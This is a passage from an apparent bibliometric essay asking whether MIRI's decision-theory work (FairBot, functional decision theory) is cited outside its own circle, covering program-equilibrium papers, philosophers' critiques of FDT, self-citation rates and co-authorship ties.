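The second paper, *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), does include a temptation to defect. The researchers first tested whether language models could understand strategies written as code, by asking them whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time even after the researchers removed comments and replaced informative class names.

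They then had agents based on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write programs to play against each other over ten rounds of revision. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round. After that they relied much more on the opponent's past behavior, and in the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and closer to tit-for-tat. This is sensible in repeated play, where a player can punish defection later. FairBot is for a game played only once, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether language models would use proofs in that setting.

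Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite Barasz and colleagues once, in a sentence on earlier work about programs that cooperate only after proving something about their opponents. That paper is the only corpus work among their 43 references. They did not use formal verification in their experiments and left open whether code written by a language model could pass it.

### Papers with no citation to the corpus

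Some of the most important papers on program equilibrium could not have cited this work. Tennenholtz published *Program equilibrium* in 2004, five years before Dai's first post on updateless decision theory. Adam Kalai and colleagues published *A commitment folk theorem* in 2010, four years before the FairBot paper. Game theorists therefore had the central concept and some general results before MIRI contributed.

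Later work can also address questions for which FairBot is of little use. The MaRDI portal's list of works citing Tennenholtz's paper includes studies of first-price auctions and competing mechanisms, as well as the papers by Critch and Oesterheld. A paper on auctions may need only the idea that a player can commit to a rule that responds to other players' rules.

Cooperative AI is also much broader than program equilibrium. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), an early agenda for the field, draws on economics and political science in its discussion of institutions. It describes several ways out of a social dilemma, such as repeating the game, changing the payoffs from outside or making a conditional promise binding. Programs that read each other's code are a technical way to make such a promise binding.

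In another branch, researchers use reinforcement learning to train agents that account for how their opponents will learn, as Jakob Foerster and colleagues did in 2017. The table below includes only papers about programs, so it can't be used to estimate how often researchers in those other branches cite the corpus.

| Paper | Corpus works cited | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| *Program equilibrium*, 2004 | None, since it predates the corpus | None |
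| *Robust program equilibrium*, 2019 | Critch's article, and possibly others | Unclear from the list alone |
| *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, 2022 | At least the FairBot paper and Critch's article | Result built on |
| *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, 2025 | The FairBot paper, in both versions, and Critch's preprint | Passing mention, though a long one |
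| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025 | The FairBot paper | Passing mention |
| Duclaux and colleagues, 2026 | The FairBot paper, Critch's article and one LessWrong post | Result built on |

### Why the proofs spread further than functional decision theory

At least four of the five post-2014 papers in the table cite the FairBot paper, and at least four cite Critch's work on Löb's theorem. These two works account for nearly all of the corpus citations in the sample. None of the three papers from 2025 and 2026 cites *Functional Decision Theory*, *Cheating Death in Damascus* or any other FDT-family work. The pattern is reversed among the machine learning papers on Newcomb-like problems, where three of the six cite *Functional Decision Theory* and only one cites the FairBot paper.

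Much of the difference is probably due to the definition of program equilibrium, which is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in a game whose moves are programs. A player submits her code before her opponent's program reads it, so her choice causes the opponent's response. If the opponent submits FairBot, she earns 2 by submitting FairBot and 1 by submitting DefectBot, so a causal decision theorist would prefer FairBot without needing a new theory of rational choice.

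CDT is controversial only when we ask what the program itself should do once it is running. By then its opponent has already read the code, so cooperating seems to give something up without getting anything in return. Critch points out that the program benefits from its decision through events that happen before it decides, and he concludes that CDT is inadequate for such cases. This is close to the question FDT addresses, since the opponent is in the position of the predictor in Newcomb's problem.

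A game theorist can reasonably decline to ask that question, because the code fixes what the program will do and only the person who chose the code had a decision to make. On this view, the FairBot proof is a useful theorem about programs, and a game theorist can cite it without taking a side on Newcomb's problem.

Barasz and colleagues mostly kept the decision theories that inspired their work separate from their proofs. They refer readers to a book by Gary Drescher and to Alex Altair's 2013 MIRI report for those theories. The proofs rely only on logic, so later researchers could use them without reading either source.

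## Does the citing run in one direction?

Sceptics would expect the corpus to cite other fields far more than they cite it. Testing this requires counting citations in both directions for each field. The outgoing citations are easy to count from the corpus's own reference lists. The incoming ones are scattered across many papers, and comparing raw counts can mislead because fields differ so much in size and age.

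### What *Functional Decision Theory* cites

The bibliography of *Functional Decision Theory* has 47 entries. The table shows a hand count of them by type, with each entry assigned to one type. The last column counts works from August 2009 onwards, when Dai published the earliest post in the corpus.

| Type of work | Entries | Share | Published since August 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic philosophy | 33 | 70% | 7 |
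| Computer science or logic | 7 | 15% | 4 |
| Game theory or economics | 2 | 4% | 0 |
| MIRI reports and papers | 2 | 4% | 2 |
| Forum posts | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| Other | 2 | 4% | 1 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Scott Aaronson's essay on why philosophers should care about computational complexity counts as computer science, and Haim Gaifman's article on the probabilities of arithmetical statements counts as philosophy because it appeared in a philosophy journal. Philosophy's share ranges from 68% to 77%, depending on how the doubtful entries are classified. Three entries, or 6%, belong to the corpus: Dai's post, *Timeless Decision Theory* and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*.

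Yudkowsky and Soares also depend on philosophers for their main test cases, including Nozick's presentation of Newcomb's problem and Brian Skyrms's smoking lesion. They say FDT borrows a representation theorem from the philosopher James Joyce. Such a theorem shows that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules can be described as maximising expected utility.

Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT paper cites very little game theory. They claim to offer one account of rationality for both decision theory and game theory, but the only two works they cite from game theory or economics date from 1944 and 1954. They do not cite Tennenholtz, or even the FairBot paper, which Yudkowsky co-wrote. Where recent program equilibrium papers leave out FDT, the omission is therefore mutual.

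None of the seven entries from computer science and logic is about training systems on data. Three of the six machine learning papers on Newcomb-like problems cite *Functional Decision Theory*, so the few known citations between that paper and machine learning are all by the machine learning papers.

Forum posts may follow a different citation pattern. Yudkowsky and Soares submitted their paper to a philosophy journal, where referees expect authors to place their work in the existing literature. LessWrong doesn't require this of posts. Nobody seems to have made a similar count for a post on updateless decision theory, so the 70% share shouldn't be generalized to the whole corpus.

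### What a fair comparison looks like

Suppose one field has 100 papers and another has 9,900, every paper has 30 references, and authors pick their references at random from all 10,000 papers. The small field has 3,000 references, and 99% of them, or 2,970, are to the large field. The large field has 297,000 references, and 1% of them, also 2,970, are to the small field.

If references are divided between the two fields in proportion to their number of papers, the number of citations is the same in each direction, whatever the fields' sizes. Suppose the small field has a papers, the large field has b, and each paper has r references. The small field then cites the large one a × r × b/(a + b) times, and the large field cites the small one b × r × a/(a + b) times, which is the same product.

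Raw shares would give a very different impression because they don't account for field size. A small field that sends 99% of its references to a large one and gets 1% of the large field's references in return seems to depend on a field whose authors ignore it, even if authors in both fields choose references in the same way. Philosophy's 70% share of the references in *Functional Decision Theory* is therefore not a sign that philosophers neglect the corpus, because academic philosophy is a much larger field and a high share is expected.

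The ratio of the two flows avoids this problem because it stays at 1 even if both fields prefer their own work to the same degree. If every author reserves half their references for their own field and picks the rest at random, each flow falls to 1,485. If only the large field's authors do this, they send 1,485 citations and receive 2,970, so the ratio is 2. The ratio would also rise if the small field had longer reference lists, so a careful count would correct for their length.

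Equal flows are a demanding standard for a small field. In the example, the small field's papers receive an average of 29.7 citations each from the large field, while the large field's papers receive an average of 0.3 each from the small one.

Age changes the expected ratio because a paper cannot cite work that doesn't exist yet. Suppose that 90% of the large field's papers appeared before the small field began. Only the remaining 990 can cite the small field, and at the same 1% rate they cite it 990 × 30 × 0.01 = 297 times. The small field can still cite the older papers, so it cites the large field close to 2,970 times. A ratio of about ten to one is then normal, even if neither field ignores the other.

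A simple correction is to count only references to works recent enough to have cited the corpus. For *Functional Decision Theory*, this removes 32 of the 44 references to work outside the corpus, leaving only seven of the 33 philosophical works. One of the seven, by Christopher Meacham, came out within about a year of Dai's post. Two others are about omissions and impossible suppositions in general, so there was little reason for them to mention Newcomb's problem. The rest appeared between 2012 and 2014, when the FDT family consisted mostly of forum posts and institute reports.

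On the corrected figures, the paper would need about seven citations from philosophers, not 33, to balance the seven it gives them. The periods are similar in length, with eight years of literature before its release and nine years since. Seven of its 49 recorded citations could easily be from philosophers, but nobody has published a breakdown by field. Even with that breakdown, one paper would not be enough, because a real estimate requires summing over the whole corpus.

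### Which philosophers and computer scientists have cited it back

At least two of the academics in the bibliography have cited the corpus. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Arif Ahmed's 2014 book and article, and Ahmed criticised FDT's counterfactuals in his 2021 monograph. They also cite Marcus Hutter's work on the probabilities of logical sentences, and Hutter co-wrote the 2015 paper with Everitt and Leike. That paper predates *Functional Decision Theory* and grew out of a MIRI workshop, so it is weak evidence of outside interest.

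A complete check would cover every later publication by the living authors on the list. Wolfgang Spohn would be a good place to start, because he argued in a 2012 article that causal decision theorists should take one box, and Yudkowsky and Soares name him first among people with similar ideas.

The longest academic responses to FDT appeared outside journals. Schwarz posted his on his own blog, and the moral philosopher William MacAskill posted his on LessWrong, so citation databases may miss both.

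MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) also drew a large response on LessWrong. The site lists 40 posts and comments that link to it, the latest from July 2026. Excluding ten comments and seven duplicates posted on both LessWrong and the EA Forum, there are 23 separate posts, including defences of FDT from 2021, 2022 and 2025. LessWrong's writers do respond to academic criticism, at least when it appears on their own site.

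### A referee's reasons

Schwarz, who refereed the paper, disagrees with the theory but says that isn't why he didn't recommend the paper, since he is rarely convinced by the arguments in published papers. He says a philosophy paper should make a significant point, be clear, place itself correctly in the literature and support its claims with coherent arguments. He thought this one met only the first standard.

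He points out that FDT closely resembles Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory and David Gauthier's proposal in *Morals by Agreement*, and complains that the version of the paper he read mentioned neither. The public preprint still omits Fisher. It lists Gauthier among earlier thinkers with similar ideas, but cites a 1994 article instead of that book.

Schwarz also objects that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss only Judea Pearl's fairly sketchy version of causal decision theory and ignore almost all the detailed ones, such as those of Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms. The preprint's bibliography nevertheless lists nine works by these three philosophers, so even the 33 philosophical references may overstate how closely the paper engages with philosophy.

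He doubts that the borrowing from Joyce works. Joyce's theorem requires coherent probabilities, so anyone certain of some premises must also be certain of whatever follows from them. An FDT agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that her supposition about her decision function is false. She therefore accepts something that contradicts a consequence of premises she is certain of.

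The deepest disagreement is about what counts as a good choice. In the blackmail case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein, a program will do $1,000,000 of damage to the victim unless she pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts the program only after predicting that the victim will pay. A victim disposed to pay loses $1,000, while one disposed to refuse is blackmailed only when the prediction is wrong. If that happens with probability e, she loses $1,000,000e on average, so refusing is the better policy when e is below 0.1%.

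An FDT agent follows this calculation even after the blackmail letter has arrived. Schwarz, discussing a similar case, replies that by then the agent can no longer avoid being blackmailed, and he calls FDT's recommendation "insane". He admits that this is not much of an objection, because neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He also thinks an engineer could get much of the benefit without a new theory of rational choice, by building a causal agent who resents blackmail enough to refuse.

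Schwarz says the paper was rejected mainly because its presentation was not clear or accurate enough, and not because its authors were outsiders. He notes that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, and he thought this paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds of major revisions. This is the referee's own account, and no one has published the reports on the earlier round.

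### MacAskill's objections and the answers

MacAskill writes that many people in the rationality community have long taken FDT and its variants very seriously, while academic decision theorists have not. He wrote his critique because academics had said little about the theory in public, with Schwarz's post as one exception. Carl Shulman suggested the critique because he wanted a quick way to understand the disagreement, and MacAskill regarded it as a sign of respect.

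His best-known objection is a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but a predictor put a bomb in it if she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand one. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent sees a bomb in the left-hand box and a note explaining that the predictor expected him to take the right-hand one.

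FDT recommends taking the left-hand box and burning to death. An agent with this policy almost always finds the box empty and saves $100, so given the initial odds, the policy is worthwhile unless death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill holds that someone who is certain of each act's outcome should take the act with the best outcome. He calls this principle Guaranteed Payoffs and thinks any plausible decision theory must respect it.

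Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft, answered that an agent who complains about the bomb is like a gambler who takes a bet he is nearly certain to win and calls it irrational the one time he loses. Demski would judge a choice by the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent has seen anything. He also thinks a decision problem should include an account of how agents come to face it.

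A MIRI employee who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* replied with an example of a bet on a coin flip. The bettor wins $2 or loses $1, but a predictor pays the $2 only to someone who would pay the $1 after losing. A person who follows Guaranteed Payoffs would refuse to pay after losing, so she never collects and averages zero. A person who would pay gains an average of 50 cents (½ × $2 − ½ × $1).

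The forum commenters did not all agree. Another commenter accepted a version of the argument for human beings. If the predictor's simulation also sees a bomb, an agent who sees one cannot tell whether she is real or simulated. If she cares only about herself, and not about her copies, she could reasonably take the right-hand box. Updateless decision theory cannot represent that kind of selfishness. The commenter thought this mattered less for AI systems because their designers need not make them selfish.

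MacAskill also argues that FDT often fails to recommend taking one box. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. This predictor does not run the agent's decision function, so FDT treats the link between choice and prediction as a mere correlation and takes both boxes. Several commenters agreed that FDT does this and saw nothing wrong with it, since no choice by the agent would change his nationality. Demski had suggested the same answer earlier, and MacAskill replied that it gives up much of the original motivation, because the intuition in favour of one box did not depend on how the predictor worked.

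MacAskill's most technical objection uses calculators, as Yudkowsky and Soares had done. He describes a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign wherever an ordinary one prints none, and the reverse. The two machines compute the same function if the foreign one's minus sign means "positive", and different functions if it means "negative". MacAskill thinks no physical fact settles what the sign means, and that there is therefore no fact about whether a predictor is running the agent's function, or about what FDT recommends. One commenter answered that the two calculators are plainly equivalent, and that the relevant interpretation is the one that matters to the problem.

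Demski conceded more, calling the question of what would follow from a different output a grave difficulty, though he believed that causal and evidential decision theorists would eventually face it too. He also said that Yudkowsky and Soares had "dropped the ball" by not defining the class of fair problems in which FDT is supposed to win. He considered FDT an umbrella term, vague partly by design, and updateless decision theory the more concrete version, which requires no reasoning about false mathematics in single-player games.

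The two sides may also be answering different questions. MacAskill says academic decision theorists mostly ask which acts are rational, while the rationality community asks more about what sort of agent to be, a focus he considers a strength. He proposes applying CDT to both questions, so that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates.

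### The complaint about LessWrong's use of academic work

Academics, in turn, complain that LessWrong's writers do not engage properly with their research. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an academic AI safety researcher, made this complaint in a Twitter argument about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a theory he published with Stuart Russell and others in 2016. In this theory, a robot tries to help a person whose goal it does not know and must learn the goal from what the person does.

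Hadfield-Menell said that for about ten years people from LessWrong had sought him out to argue the theory did not solve the problem of aligning AI with human goals. He had never claimed it did. He meant it as a language for describing one class of alignment problems precisely, and he thought a reader with research training would have seen this from the paper.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that the site had more than 100 posts and 500 comments on the theory and that he had spent over 50 hours on it himself. He pointed out that Russell had made larger claims for it in public and that Hadfield-Menell had never posted a correction on LessWrong. Lawrence Chan, who had worked at the same research centre as Hadfield-Menell, agreed that the site had paid the theory a lot of attention, but he thought much of it had been uncharitable and guessed that the typical commenter had not read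 the paper.

People can write a hundred posts about a theory and still understand it poorly, so the numbers don't refute the complaint. More important for citations, Hadfield-Menell said that the experience affected how much he cited LessWrong and whether he told his students to read it. The argument was not about decision theory, and one researcher's habits reveal little about a whole field. But they suggest that an author can know a body of work well and leave it out because of how its readers treated him, which no reference list would show.

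### Which explanations fit the counts

Of the 33 philosophical works that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, 26 came out before the corpus existed, so they could not have cited it. This explains much of the apparent imbalance with philosophy. Philosophy's size explains its high share of the references but would not make citations run more in one direction than the other. Neither age nor size explains why philosophers have written so little about FDT in journals since 2017.

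Before then, the theory existed mostly on LessWrong and MIRI's website, so poor visibility is a plausible reason for the silence. It may still matter in machine learning. One forum user reported that speakers at a major conference never mentioned MIRI's work, even to criticize it. But poor visibility doesn't explain why the philosophers Schwarz and MacAskill, who read the paper closely, published their replies outside journals. It also wouldn't explain the omission by Bell and colleagues, who probably knew of MIRI's work.

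The best explanation for the few citations from game theory and machine learning is that the work doesn't fit well with what researchers in those fields study. If so, we would expect few citations in either direction, and Yudkowsky and Soares cite almost no game theory and no machine learning. This explanation works less well for philosophy, which supplied most of their problems, although MacAskill's distinction between judging acts and judging agents may explain some of the distance between philosophers and this work.

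The errors philosophers see in FDT would explain why they reject it, but not why they don't cite it, since philosophers often cite views to attack them, as Yudkowsky and Soares do with causal decision theory. The errors probably had more effect by keeping the paper out of a journal, which left philosophers without a standard published version to answer until *Cheating Death in Damascus* appeared in 2020.

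If the lack of a journal version was the main obstacle, we would expect philosophers to have cited *Cheating Death in Damascus* more often per year since 2020 than *Functional Decision Theory*, even though the latter is longer and sets out the theory more fully. If they have rarely cited either, they more likely think the theory is mistaken or are not interested in the question it answers.

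## How much of the citing comes from the same circle of authors?

Philosophers have seldom responded to functional decision theory in journals, but researchers in other fields do cite the corpus. Suppose N papers cite it, of which s are direct self-citations, c are community citations (from authors with a documented tie to MIRI or the forums) and o are outside citations, so that s + c + o = N. A sceptic expects the outside share, o/N, to be small, but what counts as small depends on how often authors in ordinary fields cite themselves and their colleagues.

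### How often researchers cite themselves

Wallace, Larivière and Gingras (2012), in *A Small World of Citations?*, used Web of Science data on over 2.6 million papers and 50 million references. In the eight specialties they studied, direct self-citations made up about 20% of references in the natural and medical sciences and about 10% in the social sciences and humanities, and these rates hardly changed over half a century. The abstract swaps the two figures, but the results and conclusion both give the social sciences the lower rate.

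These are shares of the references that authors make, but for this corpus we need the share of the citations it receives. Suppose a group writes 10 papers with 30 references each, and 10% of those references (30) are to its own work. If other people cite the group 270 times, self-citations are 10% of the citations it receives. If other people cite it only 30 times, self-citations are 50%, even though the group cites itself just as often. A little-cited body of work will therefore tend to have a high share of self-citations even if its authors cite themselves at a normal rate.

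*Citation proximus* (Kozlowski, Pradier and colleagues, 2025), a study of economists in the United States, found that less cited authors received a larger proportion of their citations from themselves. Nearly 20% of all pairs of citing and cited papers in the sample shared an author, about twice the rate that Wallace and colleagues found in the social sciences. The difference may arise because the sample included only a set of economists and their collaborators, which left out citations from everyone else.

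*Functional Decision Theory* gives a rough idea of how often the corpus's authors cite themselves. Two of its 47 references, or 4%, are to earlier work by Yudkowsky or Soares. Wallace and colleagues counted only references to work from the previous ten years, which raises the rate. Both self-citations are among the paper's 15 references to work published from August 2009 onwards, a rate of 13%. That period covers only about eight years, so the ten-year rate is at most 13%, not much above the norm for the social sciences. Both self-cited works are institute reports of a kind that Web of Science largely ignores, so the method of Wallace and colleagues would probably have found no self-citations in the paper.

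### Citing one's co-authors

Wallace and colleagues also looked beyond self-citation. They sorted references into four groups by the closest link between a cited author and a citing author: the same person, a co-author from within two years of the publication date, a co-author of that co-author, or no link that close. They called the last group distant citations.

In history, sociology and economics, almost all references other than self-citations went to people with no close co-authorship link to the citing author, because people in these fields have few co-authors. Co-authors were still far more likely than strangers to be cited. From 1986 to 1995, economists cited their co-authors 74 times as often as they would have by picking names at random from the whole specialty. The ratio was 35 in sociology and 155 in biochemistry. For co-authors of co-authors, it was about 11 in economics and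 3 in sociology.

A multiple of 74 can still mean a tiny share of references because the random rate is so low. If an economist's co-authors were one in 10,000 of the people she could cite, 74 times the random rate would still be under 1% of her references. People also write papers with others who work on the same subject, and so have good reason to cite them. Wallace and colleagues give this as the main caveat to their multiples, which are higher when a large field contains many groups working on separate topics.

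Kozlowski and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by measuring how similar the papers' titles and abstracts were. In their statistical model, sharing an author raised the probability of a citation by about 25 percentage points compared with authors six or more steps apart in the co-author network. Having written together raised it by more than 10 points. The effect of similar content fell between these two, and the cited author's fame mattered much less. The model was fitted to roughly equal numbers of citing and non-citing pairs, so these percentages aren't real-world probabilities. In economics, then, personal ties go with more citing even when papers are equally close in subject.

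### Who the citing authors are

Ten of the machine learning and game theory papers already described cite the corpus. An eleventh, the paper on institution designs by Critch, Dennis and Russell, extends Critch's own theorem, so its citation is a direct self-citation.

The twelfth is *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), in which players write their strategies in ordinary prose, show them to one another and have a language model interpret them. It cites *Functional Decision Theory* and two LessWrong sources on tournaments between programs. It credits the 2013 tournament to Fallenstein, but Alex Mennen reported what appears to be the same event. It also says its players are in exactly the situation that FDT addresses, because similar strategies will cooperate "even without causal interaction". That is doubtful, since each strategy responds to the other's text, as in program equilibrium.

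Caspar Oesterheld has the closest ties among the remaining authors. Oesterheld (2019) lists his affiliation as the Foundational Research Institute in Berlin and his new address as Duke University. That institute is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Clifton's research agenda on cooperation. Oesterheld has also posted on LessWrong, and he wrote *A theory of bounded inductive rationality* (2021) with Abram Demski of MIRI and Vincent Conitzer. His two papers on program equilibrium count as community citations under any reasonable rule.

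Tom Everitt's tie to MIRI is weaker. His 2015 paper with Leike and Hutter began at a workshop that MIRI sponsored, but none of the three worked for MIRI. Leike published a paper with Fallenstein and another MIRI researcher in 2016. By then the 2015 paper had already cited Fallenstein's work, so the later collaboration can't have caused the citation.

Everitt is one of MacDermott's co-authors, and they thank Oesterheld and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI for feedback. UK Research and Innovation, a public body, funded them. The acknowledgement is weak evidence that they belong to the same circle, because authors often send drafts to the people whose work they discuss, and this paper simplifies Garrabrant's classification of decision theories. The main reason to call this a community citation is Everitt's workshop eight years earlier.

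Some ties are indirect. Tewolde, who co-wrote the paper on language models by Kundu and colleagues, has also written about game theory with Oesterheld and Conitzer. Tewolde is therefore two co-authorship links from Demski but has no direct link to MIRI.

| Citing paper | Closest known tie before the paper |
|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues, 2015 | One MIRI workshop |
| *Robust program equilibrium*, 2019 | Oesterheld's LessWrong posts and job |
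| Topper, 2020 | None known |
| Critch and colleagues, 2022 | Critch wrote the cited work |
| *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, 2022 | As for 2019, plus Oesterheld's paper with Demski |
| MacDermott and colleagues, 2023 | Everitt's workshop |
| *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, 2025 | None known |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025 | None known |
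| Aryal and colleagues, 2026 | None known |
| Duclaux and colleagues, 2026 | None known |
| Kundu and colleagues, 2026 | Second-hand, through Tewolde's co-authors |
| *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, 2026 | None known |

"None known" is weak evidence that an author has no ties, because nobody has published a search of these authors' forum accounts, grants and workshop attendance. Such a search would probably turn up more ties. Aryal and colleagues are the most likely to have them, because they built on a theory that exists mainly as forum posts.

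People with ties to the circle don't always cite the corpus, either. Bell's coauthors include Oesterheld and Linda Linsefors, and the group thanks the Foundational Research Institute for its support, but their paper cites nothing from the corpus. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) generalises their environments. In one of its examples, the environment keeps a copy of the agent and uses it to work out how the agent would behave if every reward so far had been zero. So people from the circle can influence machine learning through papers that add nothing to the corpus's citation count.

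### What one workshop does to the result

The shares depend heavily on which ties count.

| Ties that make a citation a community citation | Direct self-citations | Community citations | Outside citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, forum posts and joint papers | 1 (8%) | 2 (17%) | 9 (75%) |
| The same, plus attending one workshop | 1 (8%) | 4 (33%) | 7 (58%) |
| The same, plus second-hand ties | 1 (8%) | 5 (42%) | 6 (50%) |

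Counting a single workshop as a tie to the circle lowers the outside share by 17 percentage points, because Everitt is an author of two of the twelve papers. The drop is larger if each cited work counts separately. The eleven papers other than the one by Critch and colleagues cite corpus works at least 29 times. Oesterheld's two papers account for at least three of these citations and Everitt's two for ten. The outside share is therefore about 90% if the workshop doesn't count and about 55% if it does.

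Two further choices affect how the paper by MacDermott and colleagues is classified. One of its three authors has a tie, which is enough under the table's rule, but judged by its first author alone, the paper would be an outside citation. Wallace and colleagues also used the any-author rule, but counted only collaborations within two years of publication. A similar limit would exclude Everitt's workshop by 2023 but still count it for 2015, making the outside share 8 of 12, or 67%.

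Software can do this sorting on a larger scale. *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (Alam, 2026) describes a free tool that sorts a researcher's citations into those from the researcher, co-authors, people at the same institution and outsiders. One score counts only outside citations, and another also gives partial credit for the rest. Alam regards a gap of more than 10% between the scores as a sign that much of the researcher's impact comes from collaborators. The tool puts citations with too little data to classify in a separate category, because counting them as outside citations would be misleading.

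The tool would still get some cases here wrong. By default it treats a researcher's co-authors and their co-authors as the researcher's group. Critch wrote *Logical Induction* with Garrabrant, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Demski, who wrote with Oesterheld. That puts Oesterheld three steps from Critch, so the tool would probably count Oesterheld's citations of Critch as outside citations. But Leike is a co-author of Fallenstein, so the 2015 paper would count as inside Fallenstein's group. The tool would also miss forum posts and workshops, which connect this circle at least as much as joint papers do.

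With only twelve papers, reclassifying one changes a share by about eight percentage points, and the sample isn't random. The table does rule out the most extreme sceptical view, that only its authors and their associates cite this work. Topper, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite it, as does *Policy-Conditioned Policies*, and none of these writers has a known connection to MIRI.

### Two maps of the wider field

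In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) mapped what researchers write, not whom they cite. They gathered 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers on alignment, along with other material. A language model turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers that placed similar texts close together, and an algorithm divided the texts into five clusters. Kirchner and colleagues chose a name for each cluster by looking at its leading authors, then checked the name against the words that recurred in the cluster.

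The largest cluster, with 988 items, is "alignment foundations", described as research to establish formal and conceptual foundations for the field. It is the closest match to MIRI's work, though decision theory is only part of it. Its five most prolific authors were Stuart Armstrong with 154 items, Garrabrant with 95, Demski with 94, John Wentworth with 57 and the pseudonymous Diffractor with 44. Together they wrote somewhat less than 45% of the cluster, since that figure counts an item twice if two of them wrote it. In the cluster on tools such as language models, the top five account for at most 13%.

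Because authorship is this concentrated, high rates of self-citation and community citation would be weak evidence of favouritism here. Armstrong wrote 16% of the items in the cluster, so about 16% of his references would be to his own work if he picked them from it at random. Anyone new to the subject would also have to cite one of a handful of people.

Kirchner and colleagues also found that theoretical work tended to appear on the Alignment Forum and applied work on arXiv. Theorists who post on the forum reach its existing readers, and databases are likely to miss many of the resulting citations. But the count gives a short post the same weight as a full paper. The five clusters also partly reflect a choice that Kirchner and colleagues call subjective, and a different division could spread the prolific authors differently.

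Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom in AI safety and AI ethics. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on these subjects from 102,329 at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety researchers mostly work on controlling advanced systems, while ethics researchers mostly work on fairness and present harms. The analysis of authors covered the 4,564 people with at least two of the selected papers.

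In this network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within the same group. The top 1% of authors by number of connections lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the two groups depends on a few people. However, when they randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics", the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths, so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than from a divide. Only 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels, which is better evidence of a divide.

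Neither study measures citations of the corpus. Kirchner and colleagues counted items and authors. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations, which they consider a noisy signal of how people receive ideas, and they acknowledge that their method misses influence through reading. They also left out journals and preprints, where most of the academic papers in the corpus appeared, and did not draw their boundary around MIRI. Their result makes it more plausible that researchers on AI risk form a tight social group, but people outside such a group can still read its work.

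### A young field or a closed one?

Defenders of the corpus can reply that every small field looks like this. If only 30 people in the world work on a problem, most of them will have met, and nearly every citation will come from someone with a tie to the person cited. Wallace and colleagues offer some support for this, arguing that large groups of researchers who collaborate and use each other's work are not necessarily "citation cartels", in which people trade citations to raise their counts. But they concede that unbiased referees can be harder to find in tightly connected fields.

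Other alignment research also gets little outside checking. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten papers on subjects such as red-teaming and interpretability, and none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. One person did the coding, and with so few papers the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. The FairBot result compares well with this, because in A. M. Berns's 2026 Lean library a computer checks a formal version of the programs.

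The reply works against a sceptic who points only to the high share of citations from within the community. It works less well against the charge of being an echo chamber, which MIRI faced in 2014, because a closed group would also have a high share. In a young, growing field, the share of citations from outside should rise over time as people who have never met the founders find uses for the work, whereas in a closed one it should stay flat however many papers appear.

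The twelve papers fit the first prediction. Of the six from 2015 to 2023, three are outside citations under the strictest definition of a tie, and only Topper's is under the loosest. Of the six from 2025 and 2026, all are outside citations under the strictest definition, and five are under the loosest.

Part of this rise could be an artefact. Authors who published in 2019 have had years to give talks, win grants and thank people in print, so their ties are easier to document than those of authors whose first paper on the subject came out this year. Language models also contributed to the rise, for reasons that have little to do with MIRI's standing. They can now read and write strategies as code, which gave game theorists a practical use for programs that inspect one another, and FairBot was already in the literature for them to cite.

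A stronger test would list everyone who cited the corpus before having any tie to it, then check five years later whether they had cited it again and whether they had since joined MIRI, received its funding or become regulars on the forums. People who keep using the work without forming such ties are the best evidence of an open field. Of the six outside papers, only Topper's is old enough for this check.

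Recruitment complicates the test. If MIRI or the Center on Long-Term Risk hires the most interested outsiders, their later papers count as community citations, and success in attracting people looks like isolation. Classifying authors by their position when they first cited the work avoids this. Conitzer, for example, had a long career in game theory before he wrote with Demski. If he cites the FairBot paper, a rule based on that one collaboration would class him as an insider, although he is the kind of established researcher whose interest a sceptic would find most persuasive. Everitt is a similar case, since he was still co-writing papers that cite the corpus eight years after the workshop.

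Wikipedia's editors also considered whether sources were independent when they deleted the article on functional decision theory in January 2025. The nominator complained that the article relied on preprints and blog posts, and one editor called the 2017 preprint "primary and the opposite of independent". *Cheating Death in Damascus* passed peer review, but Soares co-wrote it, so it isn't independent either. Wikipedia's standard is much stricter than the test for an outside citation, and Topper's paper, for example, would fail it because it is a preprint. The editor quoted above thought the few remarks in published sources might justify some lines in Wikipedia's general article on decision theory, with the old title redirecting there.

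## How far do citation counts measure influence?

A citation shows that an author knew of a work and chose to list it. In 2014 a critic and a defender of MIRI argued at length about how much more it shows.

### The 2014 dispute

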